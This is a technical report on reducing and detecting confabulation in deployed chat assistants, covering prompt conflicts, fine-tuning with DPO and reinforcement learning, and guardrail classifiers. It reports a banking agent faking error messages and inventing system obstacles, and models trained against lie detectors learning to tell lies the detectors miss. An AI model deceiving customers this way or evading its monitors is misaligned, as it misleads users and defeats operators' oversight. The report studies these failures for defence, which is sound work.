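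Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), of J.P. Morgan AI Research, produced this kind of conflict on purpose in *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* Their work began with an odd result from a test of a GPT-4o banking agent. The agent had refused to release billing details without a one-time password. When the user threatened that "the LLM connection will die", it replied with what looked like a Python error message, then did so twice more before responding normally again. The researchers state that no such errors existed in the system. Because the messages resemble those of real retry software, the best evidence of their source would be a trace that separates the model's output from the software's own messages.

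In the controlled experiments, GPT-4o played a bank employee whose rules blocked the customer's main request, while a second model played an increasingly frustrated customer. The researchers then removed the agent's ways out one at a time. The main results for the billing agent were:

| What the agent could still do | Turns | Turns with invented obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal data it held, drop its role or refer the customer elsewhere | 360 | 0 |
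| No billing data to reveal, and no dropping its role | 240 | 14 |
| Also no citing policy and no retracting earlier claims | 240 | 71 |

The last two rows come from eight 60-turn sessions, four at each level, and the agent invented obstacles in six of them. In a shorter run at the middle level, it told the customer that a "hand-off" between the customer record system and the billing module was taking longer than expected, although its prompt mentioned only a screen that was still loading. Rodríguez and colleagues report a 3.8-fold increase between the two levels, but they averaged one level over all its sessions and the other over only those with inventions. The increase is about fivefold when both levels are averaged the same way.

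The agent in the first row scored zero, but it leaked data 62 times and dropped its role 26 times, so it often stayed honest by breaking other rules. An intermediate level, with 60 turns, also scored zero, although the paper describes the agent there citing "audit restrictions" that its prompt did not contain. Inventions begin at that level or the next, depending on whether a vague excuse counts as one.

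The prompts themselves encouraged the agent to invent details. From the third of the nine levels, they allowed "plausible explanations", and the fourth level hinted at excuses of this kind. Each level kept the earlier instructions, and the heaviest setting in the table also supplied examples. This encouragement alone was evidently not enough, since the agent invented nothing at the levels that introduced it, but it probably contributed once the honest replies were gone. The experiments used one older model, and the inventions in the long sessions began only after 11 to 32 turns, while many customer chats end sooner. Rodríguez and colleagues have not released their code or full data, citing confidentiality.

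The team repeated the experiment with agents for five divisions of the bank. At the middle level, every agent except the compliance officer invented obstacles. The compliance officer's formal manner let it say "I am not authorised to comment", which was true and fitted its role, and it stopped answering honestly only at the heavier level. This exception is the clearest support for the mechanism. A strict output format can rule out abstention just as an explicit rule can, which may explain GPT-5.2's answers about missing charts.

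Before adding a rule, staff can therefore take each case in the regression test and try to write an honest reply that satisfies the whole prompt. If none of them can, they can't expect the model to do it either. For the failed lookup, "I can't confirm the return period at the moment" breaks "always answer the question" and arguably "never mention technical problems", so the shop would have to relax both rules.

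A correction may also come too late for conversations already under way. Rodríguez and colleagues gave the agent the correct billing figures partway through a session. When the figures arrived at turn 5, before the agent had invented anything, it used them. When they arrived after one doubtful excuse, it acknowledged them but kept blaming the system. In the four trials where it had already invented obstacles at least twice, it ignored them. There were only six trials, one for each combination of timing and pressure. Still, operators who correct a prompt would be wise to restart open conversations without the assistant's earlier excuses in the context.

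## Fine-tuning on the failures found

The operator can prompt the shop's assistant to admit that a lookup failed, but some models still guess. In that case the operator can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a fairly small set of examples. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, whereas a prompt changes only its input. The audit trail is an obvious source of examples, because the full trace of a confirmed confabulation includes the exact input that led to it.

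Fine-tuning is appropriate for only some of the causes that staff find. If the assistant promised 60 days because the search returned last year's page, it reported that page correctly, and training it to answer "30 days" whatever the page says would teach it to ignore its documents. Training makes more sense for a habit that appears across many topics, such as making up a plausible value whenever a lookup fails.

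### From a flagged trace to a training example

Suppose in a logged conversation a customer asked how long she had to return a pair of shoes, the policy lookup failed, and the assistant told her 60 days. The shop can turn this trace into training data for any of three methods.

| Method | What the shop adds to the logged input | What training does |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | One corrected answer: "I can't confirm the return period right now. Shall I ask a member of staff?" | Makes that answer more probable |
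| Preference training | The corrected answer, marked as better, and "You have 60 days", marked as worse | Makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one |
| Reinforcement learning | A rule or grader that can score any answer | Has the model write new answers and makes the high-scoring ones more probable |

The input has to support the corrected answer. A staff member who knows the policy might write "30 days", which is true, but the model never received the policy in this conversation. Training on that answer would teach the model to state a number without evidence, which is the failure the shop is trying to fix.

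The training set also needs conversations in which the lookup worked and the right answer is "30 days". According to earlier research reviewed in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), a fine-tuned model tends to answer unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers its training data gave to unfamiliar questions. Examples of abstention can therefore help, but they can also teach a model to abstain on questions it could answer. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a supervised method called R-Tuning. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and used "I don't know" as the target answer when all 256 were wrong. A model trained this way on factual questions abstained on 91.3% of the maths problems in a separate test, up from 0.7%, and its accuracy on them fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. Supervised training on the same factual questions without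 abstentions also cut maths accuracy, to 16.3%, so the narrowness of the training data was probably part of the problem.

Staff should confirm the labels before training. If a grader has a precision of 60% and staff train on 200 flagged answers without reading them, 80 of the examples will teach the model that a sound answer was wrong. Staff should also remove customers' personal details, which a model can memorise, and hold some traces out of training for regression tests. If the model has trained on the regression cases, a pass shows only that it has learned those cases.

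A small operator will soon run short of examples. The shop has about 100 confabulations a month, while most of the experiments described below used thousands of questions or more. The shop can get more examples from each trace by replaying the input several times and labelling every answer. These answers also come from the current model instead of one the shop has since replaced.

### Training on a better and a worse answer

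Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced a widely used way to learn from pairs of answers, known as DPO. Earlier methods first trained a separate model to predict which answers people would prefer, then used reinforcement learning to raise the predicted score. DPO skips both steps and adjusts the language model directly to reduce one quantity, the loss:

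L(θ) = −E[ log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ) ]

Here is what each symbol means, with the shop's failed lookup as the example.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the shop's pair |
|---|---|---|
| x | Everything the model received | The system prompt, "Lookup status: failed" and "How long do I have to return these shoes?" |
| y_w | The better answer | "I can't confirm the return period right now. Shall I ask a member of staff?" |
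| y_l | The worse answer | "You have 60 days to return them." |
| π_θ | The probability that the model in training gives an answer, given x; θ stands for its weights | Changes as training proceeds |
| π_ref | The same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy | The assistant as it was before this training |
| β | A positive number; a higher value keeps the model closer to the reference | 0.1 in the calculation below |
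| σ | The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1 | Turns the difference between the two β terms into a probability that y_w is better |
| E | The average over all pairs in the training set | This pair and all the others |

Before training, the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and their logarithms are 0. σ(0) is 0.5, and the loss for this pair is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the expression inside σ becomes 0.1 × (log 2 − log 0.5), or about 0.14, and the loss falls to 0.63. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order have more influence on each update.

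The loss depends only on how the two ratios compare. It would also be 0.63 if the better answer became half as probable and the worse one an eighth as probable. The model must then have shifted towards some third answer that nobody labelled. Staff therefore have to read what the trained model writes, since a falling loss doesn't guarantee that the model will offer to ask a colleague.

Pairs can also teach something the shop didn't intend. If every better answer in the set is an abstention, the model may learn that abstaining is always better, so the shop also needs pairs where the lookup succeeded and "30 days" is a better answer than "I can't confirm". Length is another unintended cue. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) built its DPO pairs only from answers whose lengths differed by less than 10%.

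Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue, so their results are weak evidence of how it affects confabulation. Chen and colleagues measured its effect on false statements by asking Qwen3-8B, an open-weight reasoning model, for biographies and other long answers. On average, 61.9% of the model's claims were incorrect. Supervised training on the most factual of eight sampled answers lowered this to 60.9%, DPO to 53.4% and their own reinforcement learning method to 37.5%. They attribute the weak results of the first two methods to the training data, which they collected only once, from the original model, so even the "better" answers contained errors. The shop would have less of this problem if it trained on answers that staff had corrected by hand.

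### When answering is worth the risk

Reinforcement learning needs a score for whatever the model writes, including "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule for tests that can also serve as a reward in training. The instructions state a confidence threshold t, between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

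p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, gives

p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0

and the left side simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore pays only when p is greater than t.

With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) If a model is 80% sure, answering has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score. Setting t to 0 removes the penalty and restores the ordinary scoring that encourages guessing.

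An operator can choose t by weighing the harm of a wrong answer against the benefit of a right one. If a false promise about returns does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, the penalty is 9 and t is 0.9. This assumes that abstaining does no harm, though in a shop it takes up someone's time.

Kalai and colleagues propose the rule for grading but report no training experiment with it. Wei and colleagues ran something close to one, training Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, two fairly small open-weight models, on questions from CRAG, a factual benchmark. Their reward was +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the rule with t = 0.5. For each question the model wrote a group of answers, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely.

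They also tried a reward with only two values, +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. When a group contained only wrong answers and abstentions, all of them scored −1, so the reward did not favor the abstentions, and the model almost stopped abstaining.

One of their further experiments amounts to a test of three thresholds, although they don't present it that way. They varied the reward for abstaining while keeping +1 and −1 for right and wrong answers. Because this kind of training compares answers only within a group, adding the same constant to all three rewards, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, changes nothing. Rewards of +1, +0.5 and −1 are thus equivalent to +1, 0 and −3, the rule with t = 0.75. The results for Llama on CRAG, with search results supplied, were:

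| Reward for abstaining | Equivalent t | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

A higher threshold led to fewer wrong answers and more abstentions, as expected from the derivation. Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining, but they judge this by subtracting the wrong answers from the right ones, which is equivalent to setting t = 0.5. If each wrong answer instead loses 3 points, the model trained at t = 0.75 scores higher, with about 3 points per 100 questions against −2 for the model trained at t = 0.5. The right threshold therefore depends on how much harm a mistake does to the operator.

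The model trained at t = 0.75 didn't follow the rule perfectly. It got 76% of the questions it chose to answer right. If it had answered only when its chance of being right exceeded 75%, its accuracy should have been well above that, unless its chance was barely above 75% on nearly every question it answered. It was probably still guessing on quite a few.

### Fewer false statements or fewer answers

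A model that replies "I don't know" to everything never states a falsehood, so a fall in confabulation means little unless we also know how the number of correct answers changed.

Chen and colleagues used a simpler reward than Wei and colleagues did. A second model, the verifier, compares the whole answer with web pages retrieved for the question. The answer scores 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise, so an abstention scores as much as a right answer. A Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which grows as the model's output distribution moves away from the original model's, discourages the model from abstaining all the time.

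The table shows the shares of questions before and after training in both studies. Some of the shares were calculated from the published rates.

| Model and questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues: Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, with search results | 48.8% → 56.6% | 43.5% → 19.4% | 7.7% → 24.0% |
| Wei and colleagues: Qwen2.5 7B on four benchmarks, without search results | 22.7% → 18.6% | 61.4% → 12.9% | 15.9% → 68.5% |
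| Chen and colleagues: Qwen3-8B on PopQA, short factual questions | 20.4% → 18.0% | 71.2% → 26.8% | 8.4% → 55.2% |
| Chen and colleagues: Qwen3-8B on GPQA, hard science questions | 48.8% → 44.2% | 50.0% → 28.3% | 1.2% → 27.5% |

In the first row, the trained model gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones. In the other three, it gave fewer right answers and replaced wrong answers with abstentions. Without search results, Qwen2.5 declined more than two-thirds of the questions after training. That is a good outcome compared with a 61% error rate, but a shop whose assistant declined that often would need a lot more staff.

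(The abstract of Chen and colleagues' paper describes the falls on PopQA and GPQA as "44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers". These are percentage points. Relative to where the model started, the falls are 62% and 43%.)

Some of the knowledge a model seems to lose in training is still there, but the model is more cautious about answering. When Chen and colleagues told the trained model that it had to answer, it got 20.6% of the PopQA questions right, compared with 20.2% for the original. In biographies, the trained model had mainly stopped making claims it was likely to get wrong. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

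The model also kept its other abilities. Its average score over ten tests of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and coding rose from 61.6 to 62.2, though it fell two points on one instruction-following test. But Chen and colleagues stopped training if a version lost more than 10% on any of these tests, which limited the losses their results could show.

Side effects depended heavily on the choice of reward. A reward based on the share of claims that documents supported cut false claims in long answers nearly as much, to 40.6%, but the model shifted towards vague, trivially true statements. Its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. A reward for overall quality, as judged by another model, raised the share of false claims from 61.9% to 65.4%. Training on customer satisfaction scores could have a similar effect, because a customer may well rate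 a confident "60 days" above an honest "I can't confirm". With the all-or-nothing reward and too weak a penalty on drift, the model learned to give short, uninformative replies that contained nothing to contradict.

That reward would also miss some confabulations by support bots, because it penalises contradictions but not unsupported claims. An invented return period would receive the full reward if none of the retrieved pages mentioned returns.

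### How much of the improvement is training

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) reports a 58% reduction in confabulation, but the trained model achieves only a small part of it alone. The team, from the interpretability company Goodfire, worked with Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), to estimate whether a claim is false. When a monitoring probe flags a claim in an answer, the system asks the model to keep, retract or correct it. Other probes score the retraction or correction, and that score is the reward.

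In the finished system, the probes keep running while the model answers. Of the 58-percentage-point reduction in confabulation, 10 points come from the model confabulating less by itself. Inserting corrections into the answer as the model writes it accounts for 35 points, seemingly by making the model more careful in the sentences that follow, and the corrections resolving false claims account for 13. The original model, monitored and corrected in this way but given no extra training, achieved a reduction of roughly 31%. An operator that fine-tuned a model this way and then served it without the probes should expect a reduction of about 10%.

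The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer and the original 63.6, so the 10% doesn't come from making fewer claims. Scores on standard benchmarks were about the same, except for a fall from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The complete system made slightly fewer claims, 59.1 per answer. On the trained model's output, the monitoring probes caught only 56% of the false claims, with a precision of 85%, and the model mishandled 42% of those they caught.

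The main attraction of probes is cost. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 on computing rewards for the first 300 training steps, and estimate that using Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search as the grader would have cost about $344,000. They still needed Gemini to label the data for the probes. Gemini also graded the final results with much the same prompts, so any systematic error by Gemini could have affected both the training and the score. The team did check samples by hand.

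### Teaching facts the model did not know

Training missing facts into a model to reduce confabulation can instead increase it. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) varied the share of training examples that contained facts new to the model. The model learned those examples more slowly than ones consistent with what it already knew, and as it learned them, its tendency to confabulate rose in proportion.

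A later experiment reproduced the effect and tested remedies. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained small models on 8,000 facts that each model already knew and 8,000 that it didn't, then tested it on other facts that it had known beforehand. They count a hallucination only when a model gets wrong something it used to get right, so they are measuring a kind of forgetting. The main results are for Qwen2.5 1.5B:

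| Training | Accuracy on the other known facts | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, known and new facts | 78% | 95% |
| Known facts only | 96% | None in the training set |
| Known and new facts, adjusting only the attention layers | 93% | 1% |
| Known and new facts, with self-distillation | 91% | Within 1.5 points of standard |

Under standard training, accuracy on the other known facts first rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. Training on known facts alone caused no such fall, so the fall came from the new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself. Adjusting only the attention layers, which move information between words, let the model learn the task but almost none of the facts. For self-distillation, the researchers froze a copy of the model after one pass through the known facts, then penalised the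 model in later training whenever its output probabilities moved away from the copy's. This limited the fall to about 2 points.

The damage also seems to depend on what the new facts resemble. When Kaplan and colleagues taught a model that "Bergadena", an invented city-like name, was in Greece, it began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Teaching it facts about random identifiers did almost no harm, even with a million of them. A shop's product names often resemble one another, so training a model on a new range could plausibly disturb what it knows about the old one, though Kaplan and colleagues did not test product catalogues.

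The remedies also worked on more realistic data, but the effects were smaller. On 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset, factual accuracy fell 7.4 points from its peak with standard training, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training. Attention-only training lost some of the gain in general helpfulness. All of the models were fairly small and none was a reasoning model, so the size of the effect in a current commercial model is uncertain.

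The shop should train the model to quote the policy it receives and to admit when it has received none. Facts such as "30 days" should stay in the policy text, where staff can change them in a minute. If the shop trained that figure into the model and later moved to 45 days, it would have created another source of confabulation.

### Rewarding a model for passing a detector

The team deploying the model may already have a classifier that flags unsupported answers, and using its verdicts as training labels would save staff a lot of reading. But the model may learn to produce confabulations that the classifier misses. The classifier is an imperfect training signal, and training on another imperfect signal led to calculator hacking at OpenAI.

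Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested when this happens. They built about 65,000 examples in which an assistant receives some background information and a question, with one truthful reply and one that contradicts the background. They trained a detector that reads a model's internal activations, using the 5% of examples for which they knew which reply was false. They then simulated labellers who prefer a lie to the truth unless the detector catches it, scoring a truthful reply 1, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1. Finally, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on these labels, using either DPO or the group-based reinforcement learning that Wei and colleagues and Chen and colleagues used.

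The incentive to lie is deliberate and resembles that of a shop whose customers give better ratings to more generous promises. Lying at random would still have been a poor strategy in most of these experiments. If the detector's recall is r, an average lie earns 2(1 − r) − r = 2 − 3r points, which is more than the 1 point for honesty only when r is below a third. Yet reinforcement learning produced overwhelmingly deceptive models at recalls well above that, so the models must have learned to favour lies that the detector tends to miss.

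Three conditions largely decided the outcome:

- **The detector's recall.** With reinforcement learning and a recall of 95%, 8% of the trained model's replies were lies. With a recall of 57%, 93% were. The change was abrupt and came at a recall of roughly 70% to 75%.
- **The training method.** DPO kept lies below 25% at realistic levels of recall, for example 15% with a recall of 82%. It learns from a fixed set of pairs, whereas reinforcement learning lets the model try out many replies and find the ones that get through.
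- **The penalty on drift.** With reinforcement learning and a recall of about 70%, a strong KL penalty towards an honest reference model brought lying down towards zero. With a weak one, about 90% of replies were undetected lies. At a recall of about 90% the penalty mattered much less.

Cundy and Gleave recommend using a detector with recall above 90% on the relevant kind of data, training methods with less exploration, a strong penalty on drift from the original model, and a separate detector that is not used in training. The advice on exploration is in tension with Chen and colleagues' results, where reinforcement learning reduced false claims far more than DPO, which explores less. Exploration helps a model find honest answers, but it also helps it find false ones that a weak detector misses.

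Prasad and colleagues saw no sign of evasion, although they too used reinforcement learning with probes as the reward. They ran the probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training could change the activations the probes read only by writing different text. This can't be a complete safeguard, because Cundy and Gleave saw evasion with a detector that also read the original model's activations. Unlike Cundy and Gleave, Prasad and colleagues gave no extra reward for undetected falsehoods. They think it plausible that more training would change the result.

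Cundy and Gleave's experiments cover one artificial dataset and models of at most 8 billion parameters, so operators can't rely on the 70% mark holding elsewhere. If the shop trains against the same classifier that guards its live answers, a fall in flagged answers could mean that the model confabulates less or that it has learned to evade the classifier. Staff would therefore have to measure the classifier's recall again, as they would after a change of model.

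### Benchmark questions and production logs

Almost none of this evidence comes from a deployed system's own failures:

| Study | Source of the training material |
|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Questions from the CRAG benchmark |
| Chen and colleagues | Real users' messages from WildChat, chosen because they call for factual answers |
| Prasad and colleagues | About 20,000 questions written to elicit long factual answers |
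| Kaplan and colleagues | Questions derived from Wikipedia, and the Alpaca dataset |
| Cundy and Gleave | Conversations generated by language models |

Chen and colleagues come closest, because the messages in WildChat are from people using a live chatbot. But they didn't select conversations in which the chatbot had confabulated, the model they trained wasn't the one those people had used, and they measured the results on benchmarks.

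None of these studies isolates the effect of training on production logs, and we found no other public study that does. This matters because logged failures differ from benchmark questions in ways that could make training more or less effective. They match the operator's own traffic, which should help, but there are fewer of them, their labels are less reliable, and many have causes outside the model.

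The shop could fill part of the gap by training one copy of the model on its confirmed failures and a second on the same number of general examples of answering and abstaining, while leaving a third unchanged. It would then replay a later month's conversations with all three and count right answers, confabulations and abstentions separately. If the first two copies did equally well, the logs would have added nothing beyond what public data could supply. The shop would still need to confirm any difference in live traffic, with customers assigned to the three copies at random.

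## How output classifiers detect unsupported statements

Even after staff have corrected the prompt and retrained the model, some confabulations will remain, and a guardrail classifier has to catch those one answer at a time. Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant about returning a pair of shoes, and it replies:

> You can return unworn shoes within 60 days. You'll need the receipt. We'll refund the card you paid with.

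The policy text supplied with the question reads "Unworn goods may be returned within 30 days with a receipt. Refunds go to the original payment card." The first claim is false and the other two are true. Most detectors follow one of five designs. If they worked as intended, they would handle this answer as follows:

| Design | What it reads | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | One claim and one passage at a time | Low support for the first claim, high support for the others |
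| Token-level classifier | Policy, question and answer together | The words "60 days", marked as unsupported |
| Language model as judge | The same texts, plus written instructions | A verdict, often with a reason |
| Repeated sampling | Several fresh answers to the same question | A high score for any claim that changes between samples |
| Probe on hidden states | Numbers a model computes while processing the text | Usually one probability for the whole answer |

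### F1 and AUROC

Researchers mostly compare detectors by two scores. F1 combines precision and recall at a chosen threshold:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 score is high only when precision and recall are both high. The shop's classifier, with a recall of 90% and a precision of 15%, has an F1 of 0.26. On a test set where half the answers are confabulated, the same classifier would have a precision of 95% and an F1 of 0.92. An operator can therefore learn little from a benchmark F1 unless confabulations are about as common in the benchmark as in the operator's own system.

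AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen confabulated answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. Suppose two confabulated answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three sound ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The confabulated answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate or the threshold, so a detector can rank answers well and still have a badly placed threshold.

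### Comparing each claim with the documents

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. To check the shop's answer, the software splits it into claims and compares each one with each passage of the policy. "Within 60 days" contradicts "within 30 days". If the policy gave no period at all, the model should return "neither", and the claim would still count as unsupported.

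*HALT-RAG* (Goswami and Kurra, 2025) builds a detector from existing parts. It splits the source and the answer into windows of 320 tokens, runs two entailment models on the pairs, and keeps the highest and average scores. A simple classifier combines these scores with cruder measures, such as how many words the two texts share. On HaluEval, a benchmark of sound and hallucinated answers, the detector's F1 was 0.98 for question answering, 0.78 for summaries and 0.74 for dialogue. In a test on summaries, removing the support scores lowered F1 by 4.5 points, while removing the contradiction scores lowered it by 2.1, so lack of support was a more useful signal than contradiction.

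Because the windows are fixed, the detector may flag a true claim when the evidence for it is spread across passages. For example, if one passage says that footwear follows the "standard period" and another defines that period as 30 days, neither supports "30 days for shoes" by itself. The amount of computation also rises with the number of comparisons, and checking three claims against ten passages takes 30 comparisons per model. Goswami and Kurra did not measure how long their detector takes.

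### A sentence checker at a bank

OCBC, a Singapore-based bank, uses a related detector in live systems. In *RAGulator*, Poey, Liu and Zhong (2025) trained DeBERTa-v3-large, a text classifier with about 430 million parameters, on 73,904 sentence-context pairs. They built the pairs from public datasets and made most of the unsupported examples by pairing a sentence from a summary with an unrelated article.

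The classifier can process at most 512 tokens at once, so the software splits longer documents into chunks. The classifier scores each sentence against every chunk, and the software keeps the lowest probability that the sentence is unsupported, so support from one chunk is enough. For the shoe answer, the first sentence should get a high probability of being unsupported against every chunk of the policy, while each of the other two should get a low probability against one chunk.

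The team compared the classifier with Llama 3.1 70B, a far larger model that they simply prompted to do the same job:

| Test data | DeBERTa, AUROC | Llama 3.1 70B, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,267 examples | 0.982 | 0.893 |
| 386 answers about sustainability documents | 0.870 | 0.817 |
| 184 answers about credit policy | 0.901 | 0.757 |

The first row makes the small model look better than it should, because about 94% of the examples come from public datasets that the team also used for training, although from separate parts of them. The other two rows are a better guide because they contain real answers about the bank's own documents, and staff labelled those answers by hand. Both sets are small, and by a standard approximation the 0.901 could be off by about five points either way. On the sustainability documents, Llama had a slightly higher F1 (0.789 against 0.776), so the small model's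 advantage there depends on the measure.

The small model has a clearer advantage in speed. It checked 19 sentences a second on one older graphics processor, while Llama checked three a second on four much more powerful ones. At the small model's rate, the shop's three sentences would take about 0.16 seconds.

OCBC's software sends each sentence to the detector as soon as the assistant completes it, and shows the user only the sentences that pass. Poey and colleagues report that the bank's language models receive over two million requests a month, and that its busiest application of this type handles up to 100 a minute. Their study shows that a bank can run such a check at scale, but it gives no live figures for how many false sentences the check stopped or how many sound ones it withheld.

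### Marking the unsupported words

A token-level classifier labels every token of the answer as supported or unsupported. vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, uses one in HaluGate, which it introduced in December 2025. HaluGate uses three models in sequence:

1. A prompt classifier reads the customer's message and decides whether the reply will need checking. A question about returns does, but a request for a poem doesn't.
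2. A detector reads the documents or tool results, the question and the answer. It marks each answer token whose probability of being unsupported exceeds a threshold, 0.8 by default, and joins neighbouring tokens into a span such as "60 days".
3. An entailment model compares each span with the documents and labels it as contradicted, unverifiable or supported. The software drops supported spans as false alarms.

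The second model has an F1 of only 59% on unsupported tokens. vLLM reports that it misses nearly half of them and that a third of its flags are wrong. The F1 and the share of wrong flags imply a recall of about 53%. The entailment model can remove false alarms but can't recover missed tokens, because it receives only the spans that the second model flagged. Even if it removed every false alarm and kept every correct flag, the F1 would rise to only about 69%. vLLM gives no accuracy figure for the three models together. It also tried a single model that labelled the type of error directly, which reached an F1 of 21.7%.

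HaluGate typically adds 76 milliseconds to a request, or 162 in slow cases, and runs on an ordinary processor. It takes longer on long documents, where the detector alone needs about 125 milliseconds for 4,000 tokens of context and 365 for 16,000.

The first model saves work by skipping messages that don't call for facts. vLLM claims a 72.2% efficiency gain when about 35% of messages are of this kind, although skipping 35% of the checks would normally save about 35% of the work. The model classified 96.4% of its validation examples correctly, but when it wrongly skips a message, the answer goes unchecked. For example, it could mistake "write me a friendly email confirming how long I have to return my shoes" for a creative writing request, and the email might then give the wrong return period, such as 60 days.

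### Asking another language model

An operator can also use a second language model as a judge, giving it the documents and the answer and asking whether the documents support the answer. OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection* documentation describes a ready-made judge, for which the operator chooses a model, a store of reference documents and a confidence threshold. The example configuration uses GPT-5 and a threshold of 0.7. A judge's output can include an explanation, for example that the answer gives 60 days where the policy gives 30, which staff can check in seconds.

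Judges vary greatly in quality. In *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026), a researcher used his own life story as the reference, and frontier models identified known false statements about him with an F1 of 0.93. This is a favourable case because it involves one well-documented person and a reference free of errors. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, from Vectara, reports that adding human-labelled examples to the judge's prompt substantially improves its verdicts.

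More careful procedures are slower and more expensive. RAGAS Faithfulness, a widely used method, breaks an answer into claims and has a model check each one. In OCBC's test, it outperformed the plain prompt on the credit policy answers, with an AUROC of 0.869 against 0.757, but it took more than 12 seconds per sentence. vLLM estimates that using GPT-4 as a judge takes two to five seconds and costs one to three cents per request, or $100 to $300 a month for the shop's 10,000 answers. vLLM was arguing for its own alternative, and GPT-4 is an old model, so an operator would need a current price.

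### Comparing repeated answers

Repeated sampling needs no documents. The detector from Farquhar and colleagues expresses the variation in meaning among the sampled answers as a number called semantic entropy. The software groups answers that entail each other in both directions, so "you have 60 days" and "returns close after sixty days" should land in the same group. For a question x, it then calculates

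SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) log P(c | x)

where the sum runs over the groups c, and P(c | x) is the total probability of the answers in group c. If the provider doesn't reveal probabilities, the share of samples in each group can replace them, and this worked about as well.

To check a reply with several claims, a model first splits it into individual claims and writes questions that each claim could answer, such as "How long do customers have to return unworn shoes?" The original model then answers each question three more times. Suppose the original claim is 60 days and the new answers are 60, 30 and 45 days. Two of the four answers are 60, so the group probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the entropy is about 1.04 using natural logarithms. If all four answers agree, the entropy is 0. When a claim has several questions, the software averages their scores.

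Across 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with about 0.69 to 0.70 for three alternatives. It needs no labelled examples, so it can't overfit to one domain. It makes mistakes when it groups answers too finely. When some answers gave a launch date as 1998 and others as 1 October 1998, the software put them in separate groups and wrongly treated the model as uncertain.

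The method is also expensive. The shop's reply would need at least nine extra answers, plus the work of splitting and grouping.

A more serious problem is that it misses any error the model repeats. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUGUARD*, give an inequality that makes the reason easy to see. Imagine that each answer's meaning is a point in space. Write u* for the correct answer, u for the answer the model gave and E[u] for the average over all the answers it might give. Then

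‖u* − u‖ ≤ ‖u* − E[u]‖ + ‖u − E[u]‖

The left side is the error in this answer. On the right, the first term is the distance from the average answer to the truth, and the second is the distance from this answer to the average. Repeated sampling can estimate only the second term, so this design works worst on systematic confabulation. If an expired offer in the conversation makes the assistant promise 60 days every time, the second term is zero and the whole error is in the first. The semantic entropy is then 0, the same as for the true claim about the receipt.

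### Reading a model's hidden states

Probes like those that Prasad and colleagues used as a training reward can also check finished answers. These probes take as input a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token. Earlier probes mostly used hidden states from the model that wrote the answer, which an operator can't access if the model is available only through a provider's service.

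Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, avoid this by reading a different model. The operator gives the documents, the question and the finished answer to an open-weight "observer", which processes them once and writes nothing. The software takes the hidden states from a middle layer for the answer's tokens only and averages them. It reduces the result to 512 numbers, x, and calculates

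P(unsupported) = σ(w · x + b)

where σ is again the logistic function. Training on 15,090 labelled answers sets the weights w and the constant b. For the shoe answer, the output would be one probability. It wouldn't show which of the three claims was false.

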